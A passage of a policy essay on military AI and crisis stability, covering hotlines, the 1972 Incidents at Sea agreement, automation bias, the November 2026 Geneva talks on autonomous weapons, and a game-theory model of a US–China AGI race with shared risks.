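Distance also gives each side more time to decide. A drone swarm that would arrive in 100 seconds from three kilometres away needs almost 17 minutes from 30 kilometres. Radar can usually confirm that the other side's larger drones are staying back, though it can't inspect their software. Distance helps much less against missiles, since one travelling a kilometre a second would cover the same 30 kilometres in half a minute.

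An army loses least by pausing when it is choosing targets that can't move. After Minab, for example, the Pentagon could require a recent picture and a second source for every building on a target list, and a senior officer would have to sign any exception. The enemy would gain little from the delay. But Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute, so this rule would be safest if Congress wrote it into law.

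### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers would have seen the aircraft heading towards the fighting and had to guess why.

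A message like Johnson's shortens the assessment part of the time budget. The sender gives up almost nothing by sending it, and a test call shows whether the line works. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

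A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A call between leaders is also far too slow for the first seconds of a flash war, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when both governments have reports of an attack and need to know whether the other side meant it. A government whose software had fired because it mistook sunlight for an attack would still have to admit the error and be believed.

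### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two days running. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement with a few practical rules:

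- Ships that shadow the other navy keep far enough away not to hinder it, and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions.
- Crews working close together use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Nobody simulates an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Each side usually gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.
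- The navies report collisions and other incidents to each other through their attachés, and officers from both sides meet every year to review them.

The agreement placed no limit on the size of either fleet and needed no inspectors. A captain could see whether a gun was pointing at his ship, and if it was, his navy could raise the matter at the next meeting. Naval officers ran these meetings with little publicity, so they could discuss a dangerous manoeuvre without starting a public quarrel.

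Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". But it could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had sailed into Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea.

He proposes an autonomous incidents agreement on the same model, perhaps built on existing US–Chinese talks about encounters at sea. Governments would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and share information about accidents. He concedes that an outsider can't see how much autonomy a system has, and that a government would find it hard to prove a software failure was an accident. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

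The 1972 rules suggest a way around part of this difficulty, because they dealt with behaviour that the other side could see. A new agreement could do the same without requiring either side to reveal any code. It could forbid drones to fly straight at a crewed ship, or require a withdrawing swarm to broadcast an agreed signal so that an opponent would know the drones had turned back on orders.

Reaction times would also provide a partial check on autonomy. If a swarm returns fire within a tenth of a second, no person approved the shot. A slow response is weaker evidence that a person did, since software can be set to wait.

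### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz's prediction that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI bears on both windows. His account of how people come to trust a new technology helps to explain why waiting is valuable. He divides the process into three periods:

1. In the automation bias period, people think the technology works better than it does, and they stop looking for its mistakes.
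2. In the trust gap period, accidents and disappointments have made people wary, although the technology has improved. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available.
3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with what the technology can do.

Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues that show what can go wrong in the first period. People who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

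The danger is greatest when an army is enthusiastic enough to deploy software whose faults nobody has fixed. This would be especially risky in missile warning, because engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. A government with secure submarines can let the early enthusiasm pass before it changes its warning system, but one that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour of an attack may feel that it can't wait. It would then adopt the software just when its officers trust it too much. For this task, Horowitz even sees some use in a little excess distrust, such as Petrov had in 1983.

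The three periods are a sketch, and Horowitz admits some technologies skip the hype. Russia also doesn't fit his main prediction well. It has missile submarines and mobile launchers, yet it has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz suggests Russia takes this risk because it feels weaker in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear ones. He adds that autocrats may like machines because machines don't disobey. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean a secure second-strike force isn't enough to make a government cautious.

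A state that wants to reduce the pressure should spend money on submarines, mobile launchers and the communications that connect them to the leadership, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Mobile launchers are harder to destroy than talk of constant drone surveillance suggests, because the attacker must find all of them at once and they keep moving. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a strike takes 20 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 13 kilometres of where the drone detected it, an area of more than 500 square kilometres.

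Horowitz mentions that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. A treaty that cut a small nuclear power's missiles could therefore make automation more tempting to it. A large power could reassure a small one by not using AI to hunt its missile submarines, but few admirals would willingly give up that ability, and the small power could hardly verify that they had.

### Riding out a rival's lead

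Nuclear strategists say a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AGI. Under their Rideout strategy, America would make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop defences against an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

In the model of preventive war, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2, but not when it will fall only to 0.55. Preparation that kept next year's chance at 0.5 would not quite prevent war. With these numbers, preparation removes the motive to attack only if it prevents most of the expected decline.

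A state can adopt Rideout alone, without having to trust anyone. Even if the race turns out to be exaggerated, the state benefits from having data centres and power grids that can survive sabotage. But a rival may see weapons built to counter its AI as an attempt to win the race. Backup generators and repaired software are less likely to alarm anyone. If the first AGI did give its owner overwhelming power within weeks, no preparation of this kind would be enough.

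### Correcting exaggerated fears

Governments can also reduce unfounded fears of falling behind by showing each other what they have. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact each feared that the other might use a military exercise to hide preparations for an attack. In 1986, 35 countries in Europe and North America agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 or more troops, invite observers to the larger ones, and accept inspections at short notice.

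Armies could do something similar with large drone exercises, or publish how many units use a new system and how long the system took to reach them. China can already learn from American studies of the Pentagon's delays that good models don't quickly make an army better. But officials who want a larger budget have little reason to advertise this.

Openness has risks. Horowitz notes that it might reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. It can also strengthen the weaker side's justified fear of being behind. Gilpatric's announcement in 1961 calmed Americans who had wrongly believed in the missile gap, but it also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed.

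### Geneva, November 2026

The largest attempt to agree on limits ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft treaty on autonomous weapons in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

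The wording was weakened on the final night. Under the text at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Instead, a group of experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. This account comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and blames both powers. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations.

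The two governments gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. States will not decide whether the text should be binding until the experts have written it, and Russia or the United States can veto it then.

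Even a strong treaty might not give leaders much more time in a crisis. The debate in Geneva was largely about the laws of war and human control over the use of force. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow two drone swarms to attack each other. The UN's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes software that proposes a thousand targets a day for officers to approve.

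Løvold thinks serious states will now have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997 and got a treaty that most countries have joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not cover the forces most likely to meet in a flash war.

The United States launched a voluntary agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, in February 2023. Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers promise legal reviews, testing, training to reduce automation bias and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

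Most of these steps would make a country's own weapons more dependable, so it would give up little by adopting them alone. But a country that endorses the declaration and then changes its mind faces no penalty. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 lists testing and certification as possible "blockers", less than three years after the United States launched the declaration.

### "The restrained side loses"

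Advocates of speed object that nobody can verify a limit on software. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval, and a software update can remove that step overnight. A government that keeps to an agreed limit might not learn until a battle that its enemy has broken it.

Some historical evidence supports them. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and three years later it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. More recently, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined, and wanted mines to defend their borders.

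However, the Soviet programme did not give Moscow a usable advantage over the United States, whose nuclear weapons could deter an attack. Cheating matters most when it would decide a battle. A country that secretly automated its nuclear launch would gain little against an opponent with nuclear-armed submarines, and would itself bear much of the risk of an accident. Secretly removing the limits on a swarm could win a battle in minutes, so the advocates' objection is strongest in that case.

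| Remedy | Window it lengthens | Cost of adopting it alone | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Decision (stops it closing completely) | Low with a secure second-strike force | No |
| Second source for fixed targets | Decision | A short delay | No, but it works anyway |
| Limits on automatic fire | Decision | Possibly a lost battle | Partly, from reaction times |
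| Distance between forces | Decision | Less ground or sea to patrol | Mostly, by radar |
| Hotline | Decision | Needs a partner | Yes, with a test call |
| Incident rules | Decision | Less freedom to manoeuvre | Yes for behaviour, no for software |
| Stronger second-strike force | Both | A great deal of money | Roughly |
| Rideout | Strategic | Money | Partly, but it works anyway |
| Shared information | Strategic | Some secrets | Partly, through observers |

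An advocate of speed could accept most of the measures in this table. The Pentagon could check the records of a walled compound twice without leaving Groen's patrols worse off, and Hegseth could still replace his AI models every month if American and Chinese drones stayed 30 kilometres apart.

Some limits do need a rival's cooperation, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives reasons both to doubt that cooperation and to think it possible. The paper models the race between the United States and China to build AGI as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers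 that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what people intend.

A small example shows how a shared danger can do this. Suppose two careful states get 3 points each and two that rush get 1 each. A state that rushes alone gets 4, and its careful rival gets 0, so both rush. Now suppose that every state that rushes creates a risk of disaster that costs both of them 1.5 points on average:

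| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | −1.5 |
| Rush | 2.5 | −2 |

Once the shared cost passes 1 point, each state does better by being careful whatever the other does, so neither needs to verify the other's behavior. But if leaders believe the cost is only half a point, they will still rush, even if the true figure is 1.5. Hegseth has written that the risks of moving too slowly are greater, so evidence about how often these systems fail could change American policy more than a promise from Beijing would.
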